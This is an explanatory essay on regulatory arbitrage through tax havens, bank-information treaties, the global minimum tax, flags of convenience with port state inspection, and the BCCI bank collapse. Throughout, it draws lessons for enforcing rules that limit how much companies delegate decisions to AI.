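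All of the decline since 2018 comes from American companies, which shifted more than half of their foreign profits that year and 41% in 2023. For companies based elsewhere, the share rose from 27% to 31%. In 2018 the United States began taxing some of its companies' foreign profits at a minimum rate, but it also cut its main corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, so companies had less to gain by shifting profits. Nobody has separated the two effects. A government can always reduce leakage by weakening the rule that causes it, and this may explain part of the American decline.

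Companies could use the same trick to avoid a badly worded delegation limit. If the Dutch rule applied to claims "decided by a Dutch company", the insurer could sign a contract making a foreign subsidiary the legal decision-maker and pay it a fee per claim. The AI agents could stay on the same server in Amsterdam.

### The treaties of 2009

Individuals used havens differently, by putting money in a foreign bank and not telling their tax office about the income, which is a crime in most countries. The G20, a group of large economies, decided to stop this during the financial crisis. In April 2009 it threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties promising to share bank information. Every haven agreed within five days, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties. The G20 announced that the era of bank secrecy was over.

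The treaties were weak. A tax office could request information only about a named person whom it already had good grounds to suspect. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) note in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* that the United States made 894 requests under its treaties between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Havens also signed almost a third of their 2009 treaties with one another, which counted toward the 12 they needed but did not help other countries collect tax.

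Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential data on how much the residents of each country held in banks in 13 havens, from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. They could see, for example, how French deposits in Switzerland changed after France and Switzerland signed a treaty. On average, a treaty cut such deposits by about 11%. Some of that money belonged to companies that weren't evading tax. If tax evaders owned half of it, as other evidence suggests, they withdrew about 22% of theirs.

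Little of the money that left havens after they signed treaties returned to its owners' home countries. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but they moved from havens that had signed many treaties to havens that had signed few. Guernsey, which signed 19 treaties that met the international standard, lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus, which signed two, gained 60%. Each additional treaty that a country such as France signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that still had no treaty with it.

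One of France's richest people had $160 million in two undeclared Swiss accounts. Her wealth manager advised moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. Somebody had taped the conversations, and after newspapers published the tapes, the money went back to France.

The data are incomplete, since some evaders hold Swiss accounts through shell companies in Panama and the statistics record that money as Panamanian. The response was modest. Most evaders probably left their money where it was, perhaps because they thought they were still very unlikely to be caught. But the leakage rate must have been high for the money that did move.

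### Why closing havens one at a time enriches the last

*Fighting multiple tax havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2012) gives a theoretical explanation for why gradual pressure on havens fails. In the model, havens compete for clients, which keeps their profits low. When some close, the rest face less competition and earn more. They then have more to lose by closing, so each haven is harder to persuade than the one before, and the process may never finish.

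Suppose ten havens compete to hide $100 billion and charge clients 0.2% a year. They earn $200 million a year between them, or $20 million each. Large states then persuade eight of them to close, and the remaining two raise their fee to 1%. A fifth of the money returns to its home countries, but the fee on the other $80 billion brings in $800 million a year, or $400 million for each haven. Compensating all ten havens for closing would have cost $200 million a year at the start, while compensating just the last two would now cost $800 million a year.

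Elsayyad and Konrad conclude that a "big bang" agreement with all ten havens at once would cost less than agreements made one at a time. The offer would have to lapse unless every haven accepted, because otherwise each would refuse in the hope of becoming the only one left.

Johannesen and Zucman thought their results supported the "big bang". The results do show that havens outside the treaties gained clients, as the theory predicts, though the study had no data on what banks charged. Later events were less gloomy than the theory. Hong Kong gained more deposits than any other haven in the data between 2007 and 2011, and Singapore gained too, but the extra business did not make them impossible to persuade. Under enough pressure, both later agreed to report on their clients automatically.

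### Automatic reporting by banks

Much of that pressure came from an American law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010. It required foreign banks to report their American clients to the US tax authority every year or lose 30% of certain payments they received from the United States. Almost every bank agreed, because even banks that could ignore a foreign tax inspector could not easily do without American markets.

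In 2013 the G20 endorsed a similar system for everybody else, the Common Reporting Standard. Each bank finds out which of its account holders live abroad and reports their balances, interest and dividends to its own government, which passes the information on to the countries where they live. Nobody has to suspect anyone first. Most countries began in 2017 or 2018, and by 2025 the system covered 125 tax administrations, according to Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*

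Denmark provides the best measurement of what this achieved. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, matched about 650,000 bank reports a year with the tax records and foreign bank transfers of the whole Danish population. Of every 100 kroner that would otherwise have stayed hidden abroad:

- about 40 came back to Denmark
- about 20 stayed abroad, but the owners began to declare them
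- about 10 remained undeclared, but the tax office could now find them by auditing people whose tax returns didn't match the bank reports
- about 30 remained out of reach.

Hidden wealth fell by about 70%. The richest 0.1% of households accounted for the largest part of the fall, bringing money home and paying more tax from then on.

Denmark has an efficient tax office, and the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* cautions that developing countries with less capacity to process the reports may benefit less. Boas and colleagues cite newer studies of France, South Africa and Colombia that also found large improvements. Worldwide, Alstadsæter and colleagues tentatively estimate that about a quarter of offshore financial wealth still escapes tax, down from 90% or more before the financial crisis.

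Godar and Vergara (2026) report in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* that the share of the world's household financial wealth held in havens has stayed at around 7% for two decades. Many people kept their foreign accounts and lost only the secrecy. A policy can therefore work even if no activity returns to the home country. If the Dutch insurer kept its agents abroad but had a person decide every refusal, the Netherlands would still achieve its aim.

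Some evaders found ways around the reports. Parrinello describes several:

- They bought property, which banks don't report. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British real estate.
- They bought a second citizenship, sometimes for as little as $100,000, so that the bank's report went to the wrong country.
- They told the bank that a shell company was an active business, because banks don't have to name the owners of those.
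- They had someone else do the reporting. At one bank on the Isle of Man, smaller firms such as trust managers were responsible for reporting 81% of the wealth of clients from participating countries, and some of those firms belonged to the clients themselves.

Havens also differed in how firmly they enforced the rules. Parrinello cites research that found a strong effect on hidden money where enforcement was firm and no effect where it was weak. Boas and colleagues looked at people in Denmark who had moved money to or from their own foreign accounts, and found that in close to 30% of cases the foreign bank had filed no report. A haven's government collects no extra tax by policing its banks for Denmark, and Danish inspectors can't audit a bank in Singapore.

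The biggest gap is the United States, which does not take part in the Common Reporting Standard. It sends some information to countries with which it has FATCA agreements, but American banks don't have to identify the people behind company accounts. Godar and Vergara report that Latin Americans keep 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. Automatic exchange could cover 76% of Latin Americans' offshore wealth if American reports are taken at face value, but only 44% if money in the United States in fact stays largely secret. Since 2006, Switzerland's share of the world's offshore wealth has fallen, while the shares of Asian centres, Britain and the United States have grown.

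### The minimum tax and the American exemption

Bank reports don't stop companies like the hearing-aid company from using tax havens, because it hides nothing from the tax office. To deal with such companies, more than 130 countries and territories agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The tax began to apply in 2024 in the EU, Britain, Japan and elsewhere.

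Earlier agreements needed the haven's cooperation, but this one lets other states collect what the haven doesn't. In the example, the subsidiary earns €150 million and pays 5%, so it falls €15 million short of the minimum. The rules settle who may collect that money, in a fixed order that RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* sets out:

1. The haven may collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
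2. If the haven doesn't, the state where the group has its headquarters may collect it, here Germany.
3. If neither does, other states where the group operates may collect it.

The company pays the €15 million whether or not the haven taxes it, so the haven gains nothing by refusing and has reason to collect the tax itself. Small states can no longer defeat the rule by staying out of it.

| | No shifting | Shifting | Shifting with the minimum tax |
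|---|---|---|---|
| Tax in Germany at 30% | €60m | €15m | €15m |
| Tax in the haven at 5% | €0 | €7.5m | €7.5m |
| Top-up to 15% | €0 | €0 | €15m |
| Total | €60m | €22.5m | €37.5m |

The company still saves €22.5 million by shifting, because 15% is half the German rate. If the haven collects the top-up itself, its revenue triples from €7.5 million to €22.5 million.

The agreement also has exceptions. One lets a company exclude profit equal to, at first, 10% of its payroll and 8% of its physical assets in the low-tax country. The expensive chips in a data centre would count as physical assets. Alstadsæter and colleagues object that this exception gives companies a reason to move real production to havens, where previously they shifted only profits on paper. They estimated in 2023 that the exceptions had roughly halved the revenue the tax could raise, from over 9% of world corporate tax receipts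 to less than 5%.

The largest exception came later and covered American companies. The United States never adopted the minimum tax, but the rules still allowed other states to top up the taxes of American companies. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did this. It dropped the proposal when the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed in June to exempt American companies on the grounds that American law already taxed their profits enough. The 147 members of the wider negotiations accepted the exemption on January 5, 2026, in a package that the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) calls a "side by side" arrangement. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that the package carries out the G7 agreement.

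From 2026, groups with an American parent company are exempt from the top-up taxes that headquarters states and other states collect, but not from those that a haven itself collects, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). Any country with strict enough taxes can in principle qualify for the exemption, but only the United States did on the day it was announced, RSM reports.

If the hearing-aid company had its headquarters in Ohio and the haven chose not to collect the €15 million, Germany could no longer collect it either. The American government might get some of it through its own tax on foreign profits. But that tax generally pools a group's foreign profits, so high taxes in Germany can offset low ones in the haven. A haven with mostly American clients therefore again has a reason to keep its taxes low. The package provides for a review of whether the arrangement remains fair to all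 members, and reviewers might notice this problem.

In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges still prefer the arrangement to abandoning the minimum tax. Their preference is reasonable, because the tax still applies to companies based everywhere else, and those are the companies whose profit shifting was still growing up to 2023. Nobody knows yet how much the tax has reduced profit shifting, because the estimates by Gidron and colleagues stop the year before the tax began.

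### Pressure that covered nearly every haven

The G20 pressed havens to share tax information both in 2009 and after 2013. In 2009 a haven could satisfy the G20 by signing 12 treaties, and depositors moved their money to havens that had no treaty with their home country. After 2013 all the large offshore centres except the United States had to report to nearly all their clients' governments, and hidden wealth fell sharply. Wider coverage may not explain the whole difference, because the newer system also replaced requests about named suspects with automatic reports. But if only half the havens had reported automatically, much of the money would probably have moved to the other half.

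There is fairly strong evidence that small havens gave in when large states threatened their banks' access to big markets and treated nearly all havens alike. The pessimists' view that a new haven will always replace an old one fits the years after 2009 much better than the years after 2017. The evidence that large states can be curbed is weaker. Nobody made the United States accept the rules it helped impose on others. It stayed out of the reporting system, attracted foreign wealth, and then won an exemption from most of the minimum tax.

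States that limit AI delegation could use a similar top-up. In an earlier example, the rule that a person must decide every refusal cost the Dutch insurer €1.5 million a year. If the insurer moved its claims agents to a state without such a rule, the Netherlands could charge it the €1.5 million it saved. The insurer would then have no reason to move, and the host state's lack of a rule would no longer attract it. This would work only if Dutch officials could find out whether a person or an AI had decided the claims, which is harder than reading a subsidiary's tax return. The charge would also not apply to an American insurer if the United States obtained an exemption like the one it has for tax. And if an insurer moved anyway and paid the charge, the money would compensate the Dutch treasury, but households would still have their claims refused by a machine.

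## Flags of convenience and inspection in port

Nussbaum compared software owners with shipowners, who for about a century have chosen their regulator by choosing a flag. Other states first tried to restrict which ships could use which flags, and failed. They had much more success when they let owners fly any flag and inspected the ships on arrival.

### Why a ship needs a flag

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no country may claim sovereignty over the high seas, and every country, even one without a coast, may sail ships there under its flag. A ship has the nationality of its flag state, and on the high seas normally only that state may stop, board or arrest it.

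A ship without a valid flag loses this protection. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho writes in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (2025) that any country's warship may board it and any state may enforce its own laws against it. In practice, the ship would also have trouble getting insurance or entering a port.

In return for its exclusive authority, the flag state has to control its ships. It must survey each ship before registering it and at intervals afterwards, make sure the officers are qualified, apply international rules on safety and pollution, and investigate serious accidents. But each state decides which ships to accept. Some accept only ships owned by their own citizens or companies. An open register, also called a flag of convenience, accepts foreign-owned ships.

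### Panama, Liberia and their American promoters

American shipowners turned Panama's register into an international business after the First World War. In 1922 two American passenger liners moved to it so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition, and other owners followed to avoid American wages and labour rules. Before the United States entered the Second World War, its government let owners transfer ships to Panama so that they could carry supplies to Britain, which neutrality law did not allow American-flagged ships to do.

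Liberia's register was an American project. Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, helped to set it up in 1948, and an American company ran it. The first ship to join belonged to a Greek, Stavros Niarchos. By the late 1960s Liberia had the largest register in the world. A powerful country had helped to build the haven, as with the Eurodollar market in London.

Shipowners liked the low taxes and light rules that came with flags of convenience. Trade unions campaigned against these flags, arguing that a small state could not police working conditions and safety on ships that rarely or never visited it.

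Most of the world's merchant fleet now sails under open registers. Liberia has 447 million deadweight tons (a measure of how much a ship can carry), Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). These three small states together register about 45% of the world total of 2.5 billion. Greek companies own 397 million tons, more than any other country's, yet only 789 merchant ships fly the Greek flag, compared with over 7,200 that fly Panama's (ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*). Estimates of the total share under open registers depend on which registers the researcher includes. ISL gives 55% for the ten largest, while Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, citing UN figures, puts the total above 70%.

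### The "genuine link"

The Institute of International Law, an association of jurists, proposed a remedy in 1896, long before Liberia had a register. It suggested that every state should register only ships that its own nationals owned and controlled. The proposal had no immediate effect.

In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission proposed a vaguer requirement, a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, and its draft tied this link to other states' recognition of the ship's nationality. The treaty adopted at a 1958 conference kept the link but dropped the words about recognition, and the 1982 convention did the same. Neither treaty defines a genuine link or sets a penalty for lacking one.

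In 1997 Guinea arrested the tanker *Saiga*, which flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Guinea argued that it could disregard the flag because that country had no authority over the ship's owner or operator and so could not carry out its duties as a flag state. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea disagreed in 1999. It held that the requirement of a genuine link between a ship and its flag state is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor control may report the facts to the flag state, but this helps only if the flag state is willing to act.

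A UN conference had meanwhile tried to specify what the link required. The 1986 Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships would have required each flag state to have some of its nationals participate, either as owners or as crew. It needed 40 parties with at least 25% of the world's tonnage to take effect, and UNCTAD still lists it as not in force. The open registers stood to lose fees, and the countries where shipowners lived probably had little enthusiasm either, since the convention could have made their companies' ships more expensive to run.

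Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks the important question is whether a flag state is willing to control its ships, not who owns them. A modern register can control its fleet with a few offices in shipping centres, private surveyors and the power to deregister bad ships, though in the 1950s people assumed that a flag state needed ports, consulates and a navy. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have good reputations, even though foreigners own nearly all of their ships and private companies run their registers.

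### Inspection in port

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged supertanker owned by an American oil company, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tons of crude oil. The public outcry led European governments to replace a narrower agreement they had just made in The Hague with one covering safety, pollution and living conditions on board (IAPH's *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*). Fourteen countries signed it in Paris in January 1982. It now has 27 active members, including Canada. They suspended Russia in May 2022.

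The agreement relies on port state control, in which a country inspects foreign ships that enter its ports. A flag state's exclusive authority over its ships applies on the high seas but not in a foreign port, which is part of another state's territory. For example, Dutch inspectors can board a Panamanian ship in Rotterdam without Panama's permission.

At first each member promised to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called, which meant that inspectors spent much of their time on good ones. Since 2011 they have chosen ships by risk:

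1. A shared database gives every ship a risk profile. This depends on the ship's type, age and recent inspections, and on the records of its flag, its managers and the private society that surveys it.
2. The profile determines how often inspectors should visit. A high-risk ship is due about every six months, an ordinary one about once a year and a low-risk one every two to three years. Members must inspect every ship that is overdue.
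3. The inspector checks the certificates and walks round the ship. If something looks wrong, a more detailed inspection follows.
4. If the ship is dangerous, the inspector detains it until the owner has fixed the problem.
5. If members detain a ship repeatedly, they can ban it from every port in the region.

Each result goes back into the database, so a bad inspection brings the next one forward. In 2025 members carried out 16,474 inspections, found faults in 60% of them, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). (MoU stands for memorandum of understanding.)

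The members also publish a ranking of flags, which is where the registers themselves come under pressure. It puts each flag on a White, Grey or Black List according to its detentions over three years. The calculation starts from a detention rate of 7% and allows for bad luck. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are:

0.07 × N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N))

Ships under Panama's flag had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025. A 7% detention rate would have meant about 401 detentions, and the limits for the White List and Black List were 369 and 433. Panama had 338 detentions, which put it on the White List. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, which put it on the Black List because the limit for that many inspections was 15.

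| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 29% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% | Black |

A place on the White List is worth money to a shipowner. A ship can qualify as low-risk, and so be inspected less often, only if its flag is on the White List and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has audited its flag state. Suppose a ship has a 5% chance of detention at each inspection, and a detention costs $200,000 in repairs and lost business. Two inspections a year would cost the owner an average of $20,000 a year, while one every two and a half years would cost $4,000 a year.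 A disreputable register would have to be $16,000 a year cheaper to make up for the extra inspections, not counting delays from inspections the ship passes.

### Ships whose states never joined

States can stay out of a shipping treaty just as they can stay out of a tax agreement. MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, has an annex on air pollution that many states have not joined. If ships registered in those states could ignore the annex in other countries' ports, owners would have a good reason to register there.

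A clause in the major shipping conventions prevents ships from avoiding the rules by registering in a state that has not joined. Inspectors in a member state's port must give a ship from a non-party "no more favourable treatment" than a ship from a party. Ship Inspection's *What is the “no more favourable treatment” rule?* explains that such a ship must meet the air-pollution annex to pass inspection, even though its own state never accepted the annex. The Paris agreement on port inspection applies the same principle to all the conventions its members enforce.

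The clause is in effect a market-based rule. It puts no duty on the non-party, which keeps its sovereignty and its fees, but it removes most of the advantage the non-party could offer shipowners. A shipowner who registers there still needs cleaner fuel to trade with Rotterdam. The clause has no effect on a ship that sails only between non-parties, so its effectiveness depends on how many important ports are in states that are parties.

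Inspectors have more work when a ship is registered in a country that hasn't joined the treaty. That country doesn't issue certificates under the treaty, so inspectors can't rely on the ship's paperwork and have to look at the ship itself.

### What inspection has changed

The large open registers now advertise their inspection records. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) describes Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands as service businesses built partly on "White List performance". Maritime Cyprus' *Cyprus Fleet Port State Control Performance 2023* (2026) reports that Cyprus, another open register, analysed three years of inspections and told owners which faults to correct. In 2025 Panama promised to stop registering tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old.

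The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, also rates flag states on 19 criteria, including inspection results and the treaties they have joined. In its latest table, the five largest open registers each had at most one poor mark (MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026)). Shipowners have an interest in making their favourite flags look good, but all five are also on the Paris White List, which governments compile.

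This is fairly good evidence that inspection changed what the registers compete on. A register that wants customers who trade with Europe now has to keep bad ships out, whereas before 1982 it could profit by letting them in. It doesn't prove that the sea became safer. The Tokyo MoU, the equivalent agreement for the Asia-Pacific, considers its success "proved" because casualties have fallen and the casualty rate correlates strongly with the detention rate (World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). But newer ships and better navigation equipment could have reduced both rates.

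Detention figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The detention rate in the Paris region rose from about 3% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025, and the Paris MoU found no particular kind of fault behind the increase. Ships may have got worse, or inspectors may have got better at choosing which ships to inspect. The number of flags on the Black List fell from 14 in 2018 to 10 in 2025, which suggests that the large registers are not to blame. In the Black Sea, the rate reached 9.07% in 2025, a record under the region's current system (IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*). Some of the owners that European inspectors deterred may be trading elsewhere.

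### The fleet that carries sanctioned oil

A large part of the world's tanker fleet now uses an obvious gap in port inspection. After Western governments capped the price of Russian crude oil in late 2022, a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners grew up to carry it outside the cap, along with oil from Iran and Venezuela. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz that the fleet has about 600 tankers, or 17% of the world's total, and has been involved in more than 50 incidents.

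These ships pass through the Danish straits and the English Channel without calling at a European port. The Paris MoU concedes that they therefore "fall outside" its normal system of control. They do call at other ports to load and deliver the oil, but Russia and the buyers both want it delivered. Port state control works only if the port's government would rather lose the cargo than accept a dangerous ship.

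When the large registers removed such tankers, smaller ones took the business. Gabon had let a company from the United Arab Emirates run its register in 2018, and by 2024 it was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage because of the shadow fleet. The EU and Britain sanctioned the company in July 2025, apparently without changing how it operated. Comoros took back control of its register from its private operators.

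Other owners don't use a real register. The IMO now lists 587 ships under false flags, 11% more than in April (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Criminals set up websites that imitate a country's maritime authority and sell forged certificates. Nearly 40 states, including some with no international register, have complained about misuse of their flags.

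Some ships also change flag repeatedly to avoid enforcement, a practice called flag hopping. The IMO's *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026) recommend that a register demand proof that a ship has left its previous register, check its owners against sanctions lists, and tell other registers when it expels a ship for serious faults. The guidelines are voluntary, and a register that makes its money from shadow tankers has little reason to follow them.

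European governments have turned to boarding ships at sea. On November 13, 2026, an EU force boarded the tanker *Midag* in the Mediterranean and confirmed that its flag was false, but let it sail on. A maritime expert explained that the mission had no port where it could hold a detained tanker (The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia’s “shadow fleet” has no port* (2026)). On December 1, another EU force boarded the *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and found that it also had no nationality.

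Shadow tankers have already adapted by sailing under Russia's own flag. In September 2026, 50 of them delivered Russian oil this way, up from 22 a year earlier, while the number of shadow vessels under false flags fell from 120 to 48 (FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026)). This is consistent with the IMO's rising count, which covers false flags on all ships, not only those carrying Russian oil. Forces can board a stateless ship fairly safely, but boarding a Russian one risks a confrontation with the Russian navy, which has begun to escort tankers through European waters. Tankers under Western sanctions carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude in September 2026.

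Cavalcanti de Mello Filho would let states go further. He argues that a flag state that knowingly shelters such ships forfeits its exclusive authority over them, so other states could refuse to recognise its flag and could enforce the rules themselves. The *Saiga* judgment is an obstacle, though he thinks the tribunal confused whether a registration is valid with whether other states must respect the authority that comes with it. He admits that a flag state's unwillingness may be hard to establish. A government could also abuse this power by declaring a rival's flag deceitful, and the power would be little use against Russia, which can defend its ships by force.

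### A port for AI

Control worked where ships had to call at a port, so governments that want to limit AI delegation should look for an equivalent point of control over AI services. For the hypothetical Dutch insurer, it would be the licence to sell policies in the Netherlands. The Dutch supervisor could ask for evidence that people had decided the refusals, inspect insurers with bad records more often, and suspend a licence as port inspectors detain a ship. It could do so even if the state that hosts the agents had not joined any agreement. A foreign website that sells automated legal advice needs no such licence, and the closest equivalent may be the bank that handles its payments or the company that rents it chips. Enforcement at any of these points would be harder than in Rotterdam, because inspectors can see a rusty hull, but an AI service's output doesn't show whether the operator broke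 the rule. Port inspections also miss a tanker that sails from Russia to India without stopping in a member state, and these controls would similarly miss an AI service that neither sells to member states nor depends on their banks and suppliers.

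## The BCCI collapse and supervision of a bank as a whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) hid a fraud for most of its 19 years by spreading its operations across dozens of countries, so that no single regulator could inspect the whole bank. After it collapsed in 1991, governments began to insist on consolidated supervision, in which one lead authority oversees an international group as a whole rather than branch by branch. A firm whose AI agents, servers and legal domicile are in different countries would be similarly hard to supervise.

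### How BCCI was built

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI in 1972. A holding company in Luxembourg owned two main banks, BCCI SA in Luxembourg and BCCI Overseas in the Cayman Islands. According to a minister's account in Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, BCCI SA had 47 branches in 13 countries and BCCI Overseas had 63 in 28. The holding company's other subsidiaries and affiliates had 255 offices. The group did little business in Luxembourg or the Caymans, and Abedi ran it from London.

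Until 1987, Ernst & Whinney audited BCCI's Luxembourg bank and Price Waterhouse audited its Cayman bank, and neither firm had the right to see everything. Price Waterhouse then took over the whole audit.

A simplified example shows why this mattered. Suppose the Cayman bank has lent $100 million to a customer who can't repay. The Luxembourg bank lends $100 million to a shell company, which passes the money to the customer to pay off the Cayman loan. The Cayman auditor sees a loan repaid in full, and the Luxembourg auditor sees a new loan that isn't due yet. Only someone who followed the money through both sets of books would discover that BCCI had repaid the loan with its own money.

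Each government also saw only a part of the group:

| Authority | Its connection with BCCI | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Legal home of the holding company and BCCI SA | Little, since about 98% of the group's activity was outside its jurisdiction |
| Cayman Islands | Legal home of BCCI Overseas | Very little, because it hardly regulated the banks it licensed |
| Britain | Head office, and 45 branches by 1977 | The British branches, which it treated as part of a foreign bank |
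| United States | Branches that could not take Americans' deposits, and four banks that BCCI bought secretly | The branches, and the four banks without their true owner |

Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown, who investigated the bank for the US Senate, concluded in *The BCCI Affair* (1992) that Abedi had designed this structure to escape regulation. Their chapter *BCCI's Criminality* describes the bank as a Ponzi scheme that used new deposits to pay its expenses and repay earlier depositors. Most of the rich Arab shareholders who had supposedly supplied its capital had only lent their names or made deposits with a guaranteed return. Price Waterhouse eventually estimated that BCCI's traders had lost $600 million to $700 million between 1977 and 1985. Managers had hidden the losses with invented loans and unrecorded customer deposits. The bank also laundered drug money and bribed officials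 in many countries.

### What supervisors knew, and when

Some supervisors saw the danger early. In about 1976 John Heimann, then New York's chief banking regulator, stopped a BCCI-backed purchase of a local bank. According to Kerry and Brown's chapter *The Regulators*, he objected that BCCI had two auditors, no central regulator and no consolidated accounts, so nobody could tell its condition. BCCI then used front men to buy American banks whose regulators would have rejected it as a buyer.

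The Bank of England was suspicious too. It stopped BCCI from opening more British branches in 1978 and refused it full banking status in 1980, but let the existing branches keep taking deposits. British law allowed the Bank of England to rely on Luxembourg's authorisation of BCCI. Sir Thomas Bingham, the judge who led the official British inquiry, later found that the Bank of England should have refused a licence if it could not find out how BCCI operated. He also found that nobody had firm evidence of wrongdoing at that time.

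In 1985 Luxembourg's regulators, who knew they could not supervise the BCCI group, asked the Bank of England to make BCCI form a separate British company and to become its lead regulator. The Bank of England discouraged the idea. One of its directors later explained: "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate."

That December a Bank of England official spent a week at BCCI and reported that its real head office occupied six floors of 100 Leadenhall Street in London. He wrote that the Bank of England was in effect already BCCI's main supervisor. In the same memorandum, he proposed giving BCCI's British branches better status if BCCI moved its head office out of London.

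Luxembourg then pressed for a "college" in which supervisors from several countries would oversee BCCI together. Britain, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Spain took part. The college first met in May 1988, according to a Treasury answer in Hansard (1991), or in April, according to Kerry and Brown. A year later Price Waterhouse told the college that some of BCCI's largest borrowers were not even paying interest. Neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England asked for any particular action.

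In April 1990 Price Waterhouse reported to the Bank of England that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful", but the Bank decided to keep BCCI open. The government of Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family had billions in BCCI, promised $1.2 billion and a guarantee against losses, and Price Waterhouse approved the accounts for another year. BCCI's headquarters, officers and records moved to Abu Dhabi with the Bank of England's approval, and investigators later had great trouble reaching them. The Bank of England also withheld from the US Federal Reserve what it knew about BCCI's hidden stake in an American bank, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

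Meanwhile the Manhattan district attorney, Robert Morgenthau, was preparing criminal charges. On June 22, 1991, Price Waterhouse sent the Bank of England a draft report describing large-scale fraud, and on July 5 the Bank of England led an international operation to close BCCI. Kerry and Brown give Morgenthau much of the credit for the closure, since his charges would have caused a run on the bank anyway.

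John Major, in *Mr Major's Comments on BCCI* (1993), blamed the collapse on a "gigantic and monstrous criminal fraud" and denied that poor regulation had caused it. Bingham thought that supervisors might have prevented part of the fraud, or exposed it much earlier, if they had insisted on a different structure for the bank. The two views are compatible, because the fraud caused the losses and the structure helped it to last. The manipulation began by 1976 and went unreported for over a decade under two auditors, but a single auditor reported it after a little more than two years. That comparison favours consolidated supervision, though by 1990 the losses were much larger and harder to hide. But the Bank of England knew about fraud for nearly 15 months before it closed the bank, so a fuller view of the bank did not by itself lead to action.

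### Who paid

BCCI had about $20 billion of assets on paper when it closed, according to MEED's *Big bills still to be paid*, but many were worthless or imaginary. About 70,000 creditors in more than 140 countries at first expected to recover no more than 5% of their money, according to Accountancy Age's *Deloittes moves forward on BCCI liquidation with $1bn payout*.

Creditors did far better than that. Cayman Compass' *BCCI liquidators announce fifth dividend* reports that liquidators had paid out $6.2 billion, or 81% of the claims they had accepted from ordinary creditors. But the payments took well over a decade. If the money came eight years late on average and could have earned 5% a year, the 81 cents repaid on each dollar was worth about 55 cents in 1991.

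The liquidators got little from the people who were supposed to watch the bank. Accountancy Age's *Insolvency* reports that the two audit firms and Abu Dhabi settled an $11 billion claim for $195 million. The liquidators also sued the Bank of England for £850 million but dropped the case after 12 years, according to Dawn. The Bank of England kept the £73.6 million that the liquidators had paid towards its costs (Central Banking's *Final curtain for long running BCCI 'farce'*). British law protected supervisors unless they acted in bad faith, so the Bank of England had risked very little by declining to take the lead.

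### Why the Basel Concordat did not prevent it

International rules for supervising such banks already existed. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from large economies, set out guidelines for cooperation in its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), known as the Concordat. *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) replaced the Concordat and added that supervisors cannot judge a bank without examining its business worldwide.

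The 1983 version had two basic principles: no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision, and the supervision should be adequate. It made the parent bank's home authority mainly responsible for checking that a branch was solvent, because a branch is legally part of its parent. The authority where the branch operated, called the host authority, was mainly responsible for the branch's liquidity, meaning its ability to pay what it owed on time. The two authorities shared responsibility for the solvency of a subsidiary, which is a separate company.

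This division assumed that the home authority was in the country where the bank really operated. Because the British branches belonged to BCCI SA, Luxembourg was mainly responsible for supervising their solvency, although the managers and most of the important records were in London. The Concordat covered groups like BCCI, in which a holding company owned separate banks in different countries. It told the supervisors of those banks to "endeavour to coordinate", but it didn't say who should lead if they all declined.

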